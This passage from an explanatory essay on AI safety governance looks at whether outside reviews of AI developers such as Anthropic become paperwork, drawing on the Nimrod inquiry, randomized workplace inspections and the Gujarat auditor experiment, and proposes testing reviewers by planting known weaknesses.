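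Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that the company later commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour. METR's access to Anthropic since October should make future pauses easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. They can publish assessments of models and incidents without Anthropic's prior approval, with limited redactions for matters such as customer data.

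### Whether reviews become paperwork

Many people who have worked in a large organisation will suspect that regular reviews turn into paperwork, with staff copying last quarter's report, changing the date and collecting the signatures. The suspicion is reasonable, and aviation provides a disastrous example.

In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Several organisations had prepared and approved the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake with a model that has been in use for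 a year without a known disaster.

Still, reviews can work. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar workplaces that were not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspectors worked for the government, visited in person and could impose penalties.

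An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the accuracy of a review can depend on the reviewer's incentives. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

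This is the best available evidence on how to design AI audits, although a smoke measurement is much easier to repeat than a search for jailbreaks. It suggests that Illinois should be careful about who chooses and pays its auditors. Anthropic has some protections against conflicts of interest. Its policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or depending entirely on companies like it for their success, and it requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve them. But Anthropic still selects the reviewers and could decline to rehire a harsh one.

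About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it has followed its own procedures. The policy says this check covers compliance, not outcomes, so the company could publish every report on time and pass even if the safeguards described in the reports had stopped working. Missing a safety goal also has mild consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, notes that Anthropic doesn't treat the goals in its safety roadmap as hard commitments, though it says failing to meet them would reflect poorly on the company.

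In 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release and twice stopped training on its most capable models. This is some evidence that reviews at AI companies haven't yet become a formality. But most of these actions followed public embarrassment, when managers had strong reasons to act. A review held in a quarter without public incidents is a better test of whether the process has become a formality.

A developer can test its reviewers, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. Someone outside the review team could plant ten known weaknesses in a private copy of the system, for example by switching off one filter or restoring an old version of another. If the reviewers find five, d is about 0.5 and the mean wait under quarterly reviews is about 137 days instead of 46. With only ten weaknesses, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 80%, but the developer can repeat the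 test each quarter and combine the results. If the reviewers keep missing most of the planted weaknesses, better tests will probably help more than extra reviews.
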